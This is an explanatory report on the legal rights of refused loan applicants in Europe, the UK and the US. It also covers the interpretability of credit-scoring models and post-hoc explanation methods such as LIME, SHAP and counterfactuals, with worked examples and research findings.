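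According to Rijo, the UK replaced its version of Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make significant automated decisions without relying on a contract, a law or consent, unless they use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity, but they must provide safeguards. If the lender were British, it would have to tell the applicant about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and arrange for a human to step in if asked. These safeguards still apply only if there was no meaningful human involvement. British courts may take the Dun & Bradstreet judgment into account, but it doesn't bind them.

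*Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms* (Rijo, 2026) describes Spain's Royal Decree 723/2026, which came into force on 5 October 2026. Employers that use algorithmic or automated decision systems must tell each worker so in writing. If the systems feed into decisions on matters such as pay, hours, promotion or dismissal, the employer must also explain their criteria and operating rules. New staff must receive this information before they start. Existing staff can ask for it, and the employer then has 30 working days to reply.

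This decree would not help the example applicant, but it would help the lender's loan officers if software set their targets or pay. It also doesn't help job applicants whom recruitment software rejects, because they never become employees. Spain's data protection agency has separately told one company that a tool for screening job applications needs a risk assessment and real human review before anyone switches it on.

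### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, whether a computer, a person or both made the decision. Under the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, they have 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of their decision. A refusal notice must either give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Since 1970, lenders have also had to name any agency whose credit report contributed to the refusal, and the applicant can then get a copy of the report and dispute mistakes.

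The official commentary on the regulation lets lenders choose how to find the main reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The choice can change the answer, as these invented averages for the example lender show:

| | Income | Years in the job | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant's points | 32 | 6 | −10 |
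| Average of those who just passed | 40 | 8 | −7 |
| Applicant's shortfall | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Average of all applicants | 33.6 | 12 | −3 |
| Applicant's shortfall | 1.6 | 6 | 7 |

The applicant's main problem is income when compared with people who narrowly passed, but it is the missed payment, followed by the short time in the job, when compared with all applicants. Both answers comply with the rule.

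The notice can also be very brief. According to the commentary, a lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, or what would have been enough, so it may write only "income" and "length of employment". American applicants receive reasons in more cases than people do under the GDPR, but those reasons can be much less informative than the Court of Justice requires.

California has added rules for a wider range of decisions, including those about housing, jobs, education and lending. From 1 January 2027, the rules apply to technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. Businesses must notify people before using the technology and, on request, explain its logic and how they used its output. In many cases people can also opt out. The rules do not apply if a human reviewer understands the output, considers other information and has the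 power to change the result. For lending, the underlying privacy statute also exempts personal data that federal financial privacy law already covers, including most of what a borrower puts on a loan application. The example applicant would therefore probably have to rely on the federal notice.

Colorado's AI Act, as first passed in 2024, used a broader test than California's. It covered AI that was a substantial factor in an important decision, even if a person made the final choice. It required organisations using such AI to tell people the main reasons for an unfavourable decision and let them correct the data and appeal. In 2025 legislators postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026 to allow time to revise it.

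### Who falls through

The table shows which rules would give a refused borrower reasons or an explanation, depending on how the lender reached its decision.

| Rule | Software refuses by itself | Employee confirms every score unread | Employee weighs the score with other facts | Employee decides without a score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes | Yes | Usually no | No |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Yes | Yes | No | No |
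| Consumer Credit Directive | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI Act, Article 86, once effective | GDPR applies instead | GDPR applies instead | Yes | No |
| US credit rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the GDPR and the British rules, a loan decision still counts as automated if the employee only confirms the score without really weighing it. The lender can check this by counting how often its staff override the software, but the applicant has no access to those records. If the lender insists that an employee considered the case, the applicant has to persuade an authority or a court to investigate. The SCHUFA judgment helps the applicant only if an outside company supplied the score.

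The Consumer Credit Directive avoids this problem for loans, but tenants and job candidates have no equivalent. Suppose a landlord rejects an applicant after looking at a tenant score and reading the references. The GDPR probably doesn't require the landlord to explain the decision, because a person made it. Article 86 won't apply either, because the AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include private renting. A job candidate in the same position can use Article 86 once it takes effect, but only if the employer's software is new or has changed significantly since December 2027.

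Companies that apply for credit have less protection in Europe than in the United States, because the GDPR protects people, not firms. American credit rules also cover business borrowers, though the notice requirements differ somewhat from those for consumers.

Simple systems can also fall outside the AI Act. The Act covers systems that infer from their input how to produce an output, and a lender could argue that a fixed formula that adds three numbers does not do this. The GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive have no such limit, so they would still require the lender to explain its formula.

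## Why learned models are hard to read, and what simpler models offer

A lender with a complex learned model may be unable to write the kind of refusal letter that the example lender can write.

In *How the machine thinks* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguishes three sources of opacity. An organisation may keep its system secret. The people looking at the system may lack the technical knowledge to understand it. Or the system may be opaque because of how machine-learning algorithms work at the scale needed to make them useful. If a lender uses a simple formula, publishing it would end the secrecy, and a statistician could help an applicant who struggles with the arithmetic. Neither step helps much when even the statistician can't follow the model.

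Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, makes a similar distinction based on who lacks the information. Opacity is "shallow" when a bank tells a customer only that the system has decided, although the bank could find out why. It is "standard" when the bank's own analysts don't know the reasons, and research may not reveal them.

### What training leaves behind

The lender's formula consists of four numbers: 20, 0.8, 2 and 10. Suppose the lender replaces it with a forest, which is a large collection of decision trees. A single tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number. One invented tree might work like this:

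- no missed payments: add 3 points
- at least one missed payment and less than five years in the job: subtract 12
- at least one missed payment and five years or more in the job: subtract 4

Under this tree, the example applicant loses 15 points for the missed payment, because they have been in their job for three years and the cutoff is five. Someone with six years in the job would lose only 7. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on another. The original formula has no interactions, so everyone loses 10 points for a missed payment.

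Anyone can read this tree in a few seconds. But a training program may build 500 trees, each correcting some of the errors left by the trees before it, and add up their results. To find out how much a missed payment counts against an applicant, a reader would have to work through every tree that mentions missed payments, and the answer would hold only for applicants with similar incomes and job histories. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes the same problem in real credit scoring. In models built this way, the effect of using much of one's credit limit can vary with payment history and the age of the credit file. There are too many cases to list, since 30 yes-or-no inputs allow more than a billion combinations.

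The source code is little help because everything specific to loans is in the numbers stored in the trees. The program that grows the trees is general-purpose software that a botanist could also use to classify plants. The code that scores applicants only runs each one through the stored trees and adds up the results, so no one could calculate a score from the code without those numbers.

Frequent retraining makes a learned model even harder to read. Müller points out that its patterns change as new data arrive. If the lender retrains its forest every month, an expert who needs six weeks to study 500 trees will finish after the lender has replaced them. With the old formula, the expert would see at once that the penalty for a missed payment had risen from 10 to 12.

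The lender could also paste each application into a large language model and ask for a rating from 0 to 100. The model contains billions of learned numbers, and none of them is the weight for income or for missed payments. Its developer set them by training the model to predict text, most of which had nothing to do with credit. A rating can change when the applicant words the same facts differently, and with common settings it can change when the lender submits the identical application twice. The lender often can't inspect the numbers because the model runs on the provider's computers. The lender can ask it to explain a rating, but the explanation is also generated text and may not match the calculation that produced the rating.

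### Models a person can follow

A scorecard gives points for each fact and adds them up, as the lender's formula does. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), lenders had settled on this approach by the 1990s, and it is still the norm in regulated consumer lending. The points usually come from logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability.

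The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin gives an example from criminal justice. The scorecard in Rudin (2018), *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release. It has five items. Two or more earlier arrests add a point, as does being 18 to 24 years old at release, while being 40 or older subtracts one. A table then converts the total into a risk:

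| Total points | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old who gets only the two points just mentioned has a 73.1% risk of arrest. Each further point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A program chose the items and the points. Rudin warns that rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression tends to make it less accurate, so the program has to search directly among whole-number scorecards, which is a much harder calculation.

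A rule list is even shorter. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present one that predicts whether a defendant will face a new charge within two years. A reader starts at the top and stops at the first rule that fits:

1. Aged 18 to 20 and male: yes.
2. Aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences: yes.
3. More than three earlier offences: yes.
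4. Everyone else: no.

Their program, CORELS, looks for the list with the smallest value of

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. With λ at 0.005, the program adds a rule only if it corrects at least half a percent of the training cases. There are far too many possible lists to try them all. CORELS therefore abandons an unfinished list as soon as it can calculate that no way of completing it would beat the best list found so far. When the search ends, the program has proved that no better list of this kind exists for the training data. On the datasets that Angelino and colleagues tried, it usually found the best list within seconds and proved it was the best within about ten minutes.

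A small decision tree is a single tree like the invented one above, except that each ending usually gives the share of past borrowers at that ending who repaid. It can include interactions, which a plain scorecard leaves out. But a tree with three endings produces only three scores, so the lender has little choice of threshold.

Additive models replace each weight in a scorecard with a curve. In the lender's formula, every extra thousand euros of income adds 0.8 points without limit. Someone who earns 100,000 euros, has just started a new job and has missed four payments scores 20 + 80 + 0 − 40 = 60, so the lender approves the loan. In an additive model, the income curve might level off at 50,000 euros, so that income above that amount adds no points. The same person would then score 20 and the lender would refuse the loan. Staff could see the reason from the income curve.

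*Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) explains how a common type, the explainable boosting machine, learns its curves. The program fits a very small tree to the remaining errors using one input, then does the same with the next input, and cycles through the inputs this way, sometimes for ten thousand rounds. The result contains as many trees as a large forest, but each tree uses only one input, so all the trees for income add up to a single curve that fits on a page. Developers can also add a few terms that each combine two inputs, but these make the model somewhat harder to read.

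All of these forms become hard to read when they are too large. Most loan officers would struggle to follow a scorecard with 150 items. Rudin notes that older methods for growing decision trees might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate.

### The argument for using them when the stakes are high

Rudin argues that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, rather than using a black box and explaining it afterwards. She reasons that an explanation that always matched the black box could replace it, so any separate explanation must be wrong in some cases.

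Her most disputed claim is that readable models are usually as accurate as less readable ones when the inputs are meaningful facts, such as age or income. She calls the opposite belief a myth, and criticises a chart from the American defence research agency DARPA that shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain. The chart isn't based on data, and its axes have no units.

Rudin's evidence includes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1% in performance. Being able to read the models helped much more, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data was produced. The most accurate models at the end of the project were simple. This is a good argument for reading models during development, but one project can't show how often the gain is that large.

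Rudin also points out that the COMPAS score doesn't take into account how serious the current charge is, and that judges are supposed to add that themselves. She suspects many of them don't know this. With a published scorecard, they could see it at once. She also notes that COMPAS needs more than 130 answers about each person. If staff enter 1% of answers wrongly, and the errors are independent, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake. A rule list based on age, sex and earlier offences leaves much less room for typing errors.

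She proposes that, for certain decisions, the law should forbid a black box whenever an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule looks easier to apply, because regulators would not have to build an interpretable model themselves. For example, a lender that wanted to use a random forest would have to test a scorecard on the same loans and report both results.

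Rudin concedes that good interpretable models take more computation and more of an analyst's time, and that many organisations have nobody trained to build them. Companies that sell models have little reason to build them, since they can hardly charge customers for each use of a model that consists of three published rules.

### Two inputs against 137

The best-known evidence for Rudin's position comes from tests of COMPAS. The tests use records that the news organisation ProPublica collected on 7,214 people whom officials in Broward County, Florida, scored before trial in 2013 and 2014. Researchers counted a score of 5 or more out of 10 as a prediction that the person would reoffend within two years, and checked it against later charges.

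Angelino and colleagues trained CORELS ten times on the 6,907 complete records, each time holding back a different tenth for testing. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, tried logistic regression with seven inputs and then with just age and the number of previous convictions. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated part of that work on 1,000 of the cases. The accuracies below for Dressel and Farid come from Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* and, for the two-input model, from Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018).

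| Study | Simple model | Its accuracy | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angelino and colleagues | Three or four rules | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Dressel and Farid | Logistic regression, seven inputs | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| Dressel and Farid | Logistic regression, two inputs | 67% | 65.4% |
| Lin and colleagues | Logistic regression, five inputs | 68% | 65% |

Using 137 inputs did not make COMPAS measurably more accurate, and neither method predicted rearrest very well. In the sample that Lin and colleagues used, 48% of people were arrested again, so predicting that nobody would be rearrested would have been right 52% of the time.

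These results are weaker evidence about machine learning than they may seem. Rudin herself notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that its documentation suggests people could understand it if its owner published it. The fact that three rules matched COMPAS's accuracy therefore shows that secrecy did not make COMPAS more accurate, but it is little evidence about whether simple rules can match random forests.

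Angelino and colleagues also tested a forest and several other learned models, and found no significant difference between them and the rule lists. However, they ran these models with default settings and gave every method the same 13 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the person was 18 to 20. A forest can often predict better from exact ages and counts than from such broad categories.

Lin and colleagues found that two or five inputs may not be enough in other settings. They studied people assessed with another tool, whose records included facts such as employment and drug use. Ten additional inputs hardly changed the share of correct yes-or-no predictions. Few people in those records had a risk above 50%, so "no" was the best guess for almost everyone. But the extra inputs helped the model rank people from low to high risk, which matters if officials want to know whom to supervise first.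 The model was still a logistic regression, so the added inputs improved it without making its form harder to read.

### Newer comparisons

Most systems that score people use tabular data, with a row for each case and a column for each fact. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 methods on 51 such datasets, selected by hand from 1,053. It included linear models, which are essentially scorecards without the rounding, only as a simple baseline. Boosted trees and neural networks were among the strongest methods, and combinations of different kinds of model did best. A single method generally performed best when many versions of it were averaged, which makes the resulting model even harder to read than one forest.

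This suggests that the last bit of accuracy often does come from complexity, but the ranking doesn't show how much that is. Erickson and colleagues rank methods with Elo ratings, as used for chess players. Elo ratings depend on how often a method wins, not by how much, so a method that always loses by a tenth of a percentage point gets the same rating as one that always loses by a wide margin. *TabArena* also leaves out data that change over time, as loan records do when the economy changes.

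*XNNTab* (2025) reports macro F1, a measure of correct classification with a maximum of 1, on seven datasets. On five of them, the better of two simple models (logistic regression and a single decision tree) came within 0.05 of the best black box. On the other two, the black box led by 0.10 and 0.19. The choice of simple model made a large difference. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.358, the tree 0.932 and the best black box 0.974, so someone who had tried only logistic regression would have concluded that the task needed a black box.

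The lender can't easily tell which simple model to choose. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting an amount, additive models and a method that searches for short formulas usually performed best. For sorting cases into two classes, such as repaid or defaulted, no method was reliably best, and the characteristics of a dataset didn't help to predict which would be. Methods that searched for very short models also took much longer to train. The study compared interpretable methods only with one another, so its results can't show what a lender gives up by avoiding black boxes.

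*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* cites a 2015 comparison of 41 credit scoring methods, in which combinations of many models beat the rest by roughly 3 to 5 points on a measure called AUC. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen good payer. If a scorecard ranks such pairs correctly 75 times in 100, a combination of models would do so 78 to 80 times. That difference could be worth a lot of money on a large loan book, so lenders have a reason to want complex models.

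Lenders may not need a black box to get most of the gain in accuracy. In *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, Billa and colleagues cite tests from 2023 in which explainable boosting machines performed about as well as XGBoost, a widely used program for building boosted trees. If that holds for other loan data, the curved effects of individual variables matter more than complicated interactions between them. Billa and colleagues also cite a comparison centred on additive models that found strong evidence that a model doesn't have to be less accurate to be interpretable.

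The comparisons support the weaker of Rudin's proposals better than a general claim that readable models lose no accuracy. The loss of accuracy is often small on tables of meaningful facts, but sometimes it is large, and an organisation has to test several readable models to find out which applies.

### Images, borrowed scores and bad formulas

Rudin's argument applies most directly to inputs that are meaningful individually. A single dot in an X-ray or word fragment in a letter is not, so a scorecard with a weight for each dot would be inaccurate and unreadable. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review of the field, holds that simple models often have low accuracy on complex tasks and that deep neural networks do better because they can extract information from data like these. Rudin accepts that neural networks have brought large gains in computer vision, but she thinks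 developers can still make them somewhat readable without losing accuracy, for instance by designing models that compare a new case with known ones.

Image models do need some kind of check. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays whose developers found it relied on the word "portable", which was printed on images from mobile machines. The word indicated the equipment rather than anything about the patient's body, so the network could have become much less accurate if a hospital changed its machines.

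An interpretable model can also have inputs that nobody can interpret. Suppose the lender adds a rule to its formula that subtracts 15 points if a credit bureau's score is below some limit. The lender can still follow its own arithmetic, but if the bureau keeps its method secret, an applicant who loses those points learns only that the bureau's score was too low, not why. A language model that rates the "stability" of someone's bank statements would cause the same problem. Checking a readable model therefore has to include checking where each input comes from.

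A readable model can still be wrong. The lender's formula approves the high earner with four missed payments, and anyone who reads the formula can see why, but the lender may never have looked at such a case.

A less obvious weakness of the rule lists is that they can change depending on which records the researchers hold back from training. In seven of the ten training rounds, CORELS produced lists like the one above, with three rules for predicting a new charge. In the other three, it added a rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three earlier offences. A 24-year-old with two earlier offences would therefore get a "no" from seven of the lists and a "yes" from the other three. Both versions are easy to read, but the defendant can't learn from either one why it should apply.

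### Whether people use a readable model better

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested how people use a readable model. They registered their hypotheses beforehand and ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with a model's help.

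In the first experiment, 1,250 people were randomly divided into five groups of about 250. One group had no model. The other four saw the same predictions for the same apartments, but the model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. After ten practice apartments, participants saw twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw the prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

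People who saw the two-input model with its weights were best at guessing what it would predict. They also reported more confidence in it than people who saw the eight-input model with hidden weights, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely. Having any model helped on ordinary apartments, but participants in all four groups would have done better on average if they had copied the model's predictions.

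The researchers ended with two trick cases. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overvalued one of them, an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to this inflated prediction than people who could not, although the weights should have helped them notice the problem. They also made larger errors on the other case, a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

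A second experiment with 750 people and prices closer to the American average gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and visible weights no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on display had distracted people from the odd floor plan. They tested this on another 800 people by showing half a warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again made people worse at correcting the model if they saw no warning, but made no significant difference if they did.

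The participants were members of the public with no training in valuing property, and all four experiments used one kind of model and one task. Experienced loan officers might do better. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) offers a partial check with a different task, in which people picked the more accurate of two models. They did best when the explanation came from a simple linear model, which agrees with the earlier work. But the number of inputs had no detectable effect on their choices.

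These results give the lender reason to doubt that loan officers will catch the formula's mistakes just because it is on their screens. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before they see the model, and alerting them to unusual cases. For example, the lender's software could flag an applicant with a high income and several missed payments.

The researchers did benefit from being able to read the model. They invented the apartment with three bathrooms because they saw the $350,000 weight and realised where the model would fail. The lender's developers could find the high earner with four missed payments in the same way, before anyone applied for a loan. With a model of 500 trees, they would have to test one invented applicant after another to find such a case.

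## Explaining a single decision

When nobody can read a lender's model, the lender usually finds reasons for a refusal with a post-hoc method, which runs the model on many inputs and summarises how the output changes. Pratama and Tseng describe this practice as close to a default in credit risk management (*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, 2026). American regulators withdrew their guidance on complex credit models in May 2025, but lenders still had to state specific reasons, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes.

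The example lender doesn't need such methods, but it is useful for trying them out because a reader can check each answer against the formula.

### Fitting a simple model around one applicant

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed explaining a prediction with a small model that imitates the large one only near the case in question. They called the method LIME, for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. The program invents many variations on the applicant, such as someone with a slightly higher income or one more missed payment, and asks the large model to score each of them. It then looks for the small model g that minimises

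sum over all variations of: closeness to the applicant × (large model's score − g's score)²

The small model is usually a weighted sum with a limit on how many inputs it may use. Its weights are the explanation.

If LIME uses the lender's inputs in their original units, it recovers the weights 0.8, 2 and −10. From these the applicant can work out how the score would respond to small changes in the inputs, but not which fact did most to keep the score below 60.

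LIME only needs to feed a model inputs and see its outputs, so it works on any model. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a laptop to explain a prediction from a model made of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds. They also tried it on a program that sorted newsgroup posts into atheism and Christianity. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have trusted the program, because it classified about 94% of held-out posts correctly.

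### Dividing the score among the inputs

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gives each input a share of the score. It borrows a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs other than i. f(S) is the model's expected score when only the inputs in S are known. The last bracket is the change in expected score when input i is also known. The factorials weight these changes so that φᵢ is the average change over all the orders in which the inputs could be revealed.

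Suppose this year the lender's average applicant earns 45,000 euros, has five years in the job and 0.5 missed payments, and so scores 61. (The American refusal notice earlier used averages from a different year.) Replacing the average income with the example applicant's lowers the score to 57. The applicant's three years in the job then lower it to 53, and the missed payment to 48. The order of these replacements doesn't matter, because the formula only adds its terms. For any such formula, Lundberg and Lee's rule reduces to weight × (applicant's value − average value), provided the inputs are independent.

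The lender could also compare the applicant with the people it approved. On average, they earn 52,000 euros, have been in their job for six years, have missed 0.2 payments, and score 71.6.

| Compared with | Income | Years in the job | Missed payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (61) | −4 | −4 | −5 | −13 |
| Average approved applicant (71.6) | −9.6 | −6 | −8 | −23.6 |

As with the American refusal notice, the main reason depends on the comparison. Missed payments are the main reason in the first row, and income is the main reason in the second.

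Lundberg and Lee's main argument for SHAP is a proof that, among methods that explain a score as a sum of shares, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The shares must add up to the score, a missing input must get a share of zero, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before. They also say that LIME's usual settings violate at least one of these conditions. But the proof doesn't determine whom to compare the applicant with.

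Calculating the shares exactly is also slow, because the number of sets S doubles with every extra input. Programs therefore estimate the shares from samples, and often treat the inputs as independent. This may mean scoring combinations that hardly exist, such as a trainee's income with thirty years in the same job.

### Stating what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts that would have led to a different result, without revealing how the model works internally. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have received it with £45,000. They define an ideal counterfactual as one that changes the facts as little as possible.

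The refusal letter shown earlier gave the example applicant two counterfactuals, an income of 55,000 euros and nine years in the job. Having no missed payment and one more year in the job would also have produced a score of 60. Which of the three is the smallest change depends on how the lender measures distance. The applicant is 15,000 euros short of the income target and six years short of the nine-year target. The nine-year target is closer if the lender counts 10,000 euros as equal to six years, but the income target is closer if it counts 15,000 euros as equal to four years. Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of measure open and often prefer several different counterfactuals to the single closest one, partly because people can change some facts more easily than others. The applicant can look for a better-paid job, for example, but cannot undo a missed payment.

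"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" argues that explanations should help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, and that none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic. It proposes that organisations give people counterfactuals, which describe what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Organisations would give them for both favourable and unfavourable automated decisions, even if a human played some part in them.

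### When one fact depends on another

The lender's formula is an easy case because it has no interactions. Suppose the lender also subtracts 12 points from anyone who earns less than 45,000 euros and has missed a payment. The applicant's score then falls from 48 to 36.

SHAP can divide this penalty by comparing the applicant with someone who has neither problem. If the low income is added to that person's profile first, the score doesn't change, and adding the missed payment then lowers it by 12 points. In the other order, the low income lowers the score by 12. SHAP averages the two orders and assigns −6 to each problem. But fixing either problem would restore all 12 points, so an applicant who reads the −6 as what they would gain by fixing that problem underestimates the gain by half.

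LIME's explanation depends on how far from the applicant it samples. Suppose it samples three incomes, weighted equally, with the missed payment held fixed. If the incomes are 38,000, 40,000 and 42,000 euros, everyone gets the penalty, and the fitted weight for income is 0.8 per thousand euros. If they are 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000 euros, one of the three people escapes the penalty, and the weight rises to 1.4.

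The counterfactual about income is still true, because with 55,000 euros the applicant would avoid the penalty and score 60, as under the old formula. But the applicant can't learn from it that the lender has added a rule. The nine-year counterfactual is no longer true, because the applicant would now need fifteen years.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) summarises theoretical work on explaining complex models. This includes their 2025 result that attributions for a single case are informative only about sufficiently simple models. SHAP values can be unstable even for a complex model without interactions. The recipient can't tell from the explanation alone whether the model is simple enough. Providers can also deliberately make explanations misleading.

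Ribeiro and colleagues had already acknowledged that if a model is highly nonlinear even for cases close to the applicant's, there may be no weighted sum that describes it accurately. They proposed measuring how well the small model fits the large one near that case and showing the user the result. This would help a developer, but an applicant who learns that the fit is poor still has no usable reason for the refusal.

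### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They expected the methods to agree on the leading inputs, their order and the direction of their effects, though not on the exact numbers. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

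Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 inputs each. They also disagreed at least as much for neural networks as for logistic regression. On images, by contrast, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement.

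Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Four of the six use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. For the lender's formula the gradients are 0.8, 2 and −10, so a method that ranks inputs by gradient alone puts missed payments first and income last. Another method multiplies each gradient by the applicant's own value, which gives 32, 6 and −10 and puts income first. Both describe the formula accurately, since the first measures its sensitivity to each input and the second measures how many points each input contributed. Krishna and colleagues found that these two methods consistently disagreed on the COMPAS data, whatever the model.

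More recent comparisons on credit data are somewhat more favourable. *XALIGN* (2026) compares LIME with two versions of SHAP on German Credit and finds that they broadly agree on direction. For example, all three tend to treat a short loan as neutral or as a sign of lower risk. Pratama and Tseng used 32,581 loan applications and a combination of five models, and found that LIME and SHAP shared eight of their ten most important inputs but agreed only weakly on the order. When an American refusal notice lists a few main reasons, the order determines which ones the applicant sees.

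Income raised the predicted risk for about half the applicants and lowered it for the other half, which Pratama and Tseng also count as a sign of instability. That seems too harsh. In the lender's formula, SHAP gives everyone with an above-average income a positive share and everyone else a negative one, so one would expect an even split.

The reasons an applicant is given can also depend on which kind of model the lender chose. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models on 24 datasets. Models of different types received different attributions even when their predictions were equivalent. The attributions may all have been right, since two models can arrive at the same score in different ways. But a lender using a random forest might give an applicant "income" as the reason, while a lender using a neural network gives "missed payments"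 for what is in effect the same decision.

### Testing an explanation against the model

The obvious way to settle a disagreement between explanations is to test which is more faithful, meaning which describes the model's behaviour more accurately. In one of several such tests, researchers remove the inputs that an explanation names and check whether the model's output changes. In another, they keep only those inputs and check whether the output stays the same.

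The 12-point penalty shows how the tests can conflict. Suppose the lender's explanation is "missed payment". Removing the missed payment removes the penalty, so the explanation passes the first test. But a missed payment without the low income brings no penalty, so the explanation fails the second.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that these two tests, and a third that checks whether attributions predict changes in the score, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They think this happens because the demand for an accurate explanation leaves open what the explanation claims about the model, not because of measurement error. In their view, whoever runs the test has to decide what the explanation claims and justify that choice based on the purpose.

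Shanklin and colleagues try this on American refusal notices, using a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing which reasons to list. The procedure ranks possible notices of a fixed length by the average contribution of the reasons they list. They conclude that the legal setting supports some of the choices behind the procedure and leaves others unresolved. If a regulator requires faithful explanations but doesn't specify a test, the lender can therefore choose a test that its explanations pass.

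### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

Some people who are refused a loan accept the decision and want to know how to get the loan next time, which researchers call recourse. Others think the lender made a mistake and need evidence against the decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the common explanation methods are of little use for contesting a decision.

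Freiesleben and colleagues examine a familiar argument for explanations, that an absurd explanation can show a decision to be wrong. For example, LIME might indicate that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. That looks absurd, and the applicant may think it proves the refusal wrong. They prove that, even if the applicant's intuition is correct, such a conflict shows only that the model is inaccurate somewhere near this applicant, and most models are inaccurate somewhere. They reach a similar result for counterfactuals and for Anchors, a method that looks for a set of facts sufficient to fix the decision.

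The intuition that similar cases should get similar decisions may also be wrong. A 17-year-old and an 18-year-old with otherwise identical files can properly receive different decisions, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign a loan contract. This weakens a proposal in Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work*, which suggests that a company may need to show workers similar inputs that led to different outputs if it cannot describe what a parameter means. Such examples would help workers see how the system behaves, but by this argument they would rarely be enough to overturn a decision.

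Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that should persuade a decision maker by its own standards. The simplest is proof that an input was wrong. For example, a lender may have an applicant's income on file as 40,000 euros when the applicant can prove that it is 55,000, an income at which the lender's own formula would approve the loan. To find out whether an error changed the decision, the applicant needs to see the stored data and try other values in the model.

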